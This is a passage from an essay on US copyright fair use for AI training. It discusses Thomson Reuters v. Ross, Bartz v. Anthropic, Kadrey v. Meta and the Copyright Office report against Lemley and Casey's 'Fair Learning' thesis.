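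Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, takes it to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. The court's own summary of its holding is narrower, resting on Ross's plan to compete directly and its very similar purpose. The court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, also expects the ruling to matter in those cases, in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance (2026), in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v.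 ROSS*, objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect words when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Under that rule, Ross would not have needed fair use to copy a headnote that was close to the only short way of stating a point of law.

Five months earlier, the same court had favored the copier in *ASTM v. UpCodes*, holding that a website had probably made fair use of private technical standards when it published them in full, because building codes had incorporated them into law. Lemley and Casey had argued for protecting copies of such standards, since people read them to find out what the law requires, but they excluded commercial sale. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that the standards body had failed to prove that the website took over its market, whereas Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm. Another firm, Reed Smith, warns against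 reading *UpCodes* as permission to train AI on creative works.

### Models that write

The lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI differ from Ross's case. Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's program was not generative, the headnotes were not very creative, and the two products competed more directly. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on books and language models within two days of each other.

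In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was "quintessentially transformative" (Winters and Mechling, 2025, *Novel Ruling Offers Framework for 'Fair Use' of Copyrighted Material for Training AI Systems*). He compared the model to a reader who studies the classics and then writes in a blend of their styles. His reasoning is close to Lemley and Casey's distinction between learning and output, and the authors suing Anthropic had not complained of any infringing output. He also agreed with Lemley and Casey about licensing, holding that authors have no right to a market for training licences.

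However, Alsup refused to excuse the pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded and kept. The test in *Fair Learning* depends on what the developer wants from a work, not on where the copy came from. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and Mills dates the court's approval to July 2026. The settlement left the ruling on training untested on appeal, but it supports the warning about statutory damages, since Anthropic paid despite having won the argument about learning.

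Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta* because the writers suing it had produced too little evidence of harm to their sales. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed that the training was highly transformative and that a claim for lost training fees is circular. But he rejected the central step in Lemley and Casey's argument as it applies to language models. Meta had said that its model learned only statistical patterns, such as word order, word choice and grammar, and Chhabria replied that these are how people express their ideas.

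Lemley and Casey had treated language much like stop signs. They wrote that a program that generates text needs to learn how words follow one another in ordinary conversation, not anyone's turn of phrase. That was plausible for a program learning basic grammar, but it is much less plausible for one learning from novels how to write a tense scene, because there the useful pattern is hard to separate from the novelist's expression.

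Chhabria also doubted that paying authors would stop the technology, because he thought companies that expected to earn billions from it would find a way to compensate them. This answers the claim that no training would happen without fair use, at least for rich companies. It is a weaker answer to Lemley and Casey's worry about competition, because a small developer may not be able to afford what Meta can.

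He was mainly concerned that models could flood the market. A human romance writer may lose sales to a model that produces thousands of romance novels, even if none of them is similar to any particular book. Lemley and Casey accepted that competing outputs make fair use harder to establish, but their examples are close substitutes, such as a translation of a whole book. They do not say whether a flood of dissimilar books "directly interferes" with an author's core market. If it does, their exception would cover many commercial text generators, and the general permission to train would mostly protect systems that recognise or analyse things.

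The US Copyright Office reached similar conclusions in a May 2025 report, which does not bind the courts. It accepted that training is often transformative and that a model built for research or analysis has a stronger claim to fair use than one that produces competing works. It rejected the idea that training is inherently non-expressive, because language models absorb how authors choose and arrange their words. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, because people remember works imperfectly, while developers make exact copies that a machine can analyse almost instantly. Where licences for training are available or likely to become so, the Office would count lost fees against the developer, which neither Alsup nor Chhabria was willing to do.

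### Casey after March 2021

The last affiliation found for Casey is the CARS fellowship that the author note to *Fair Learning* lists in March 2021.
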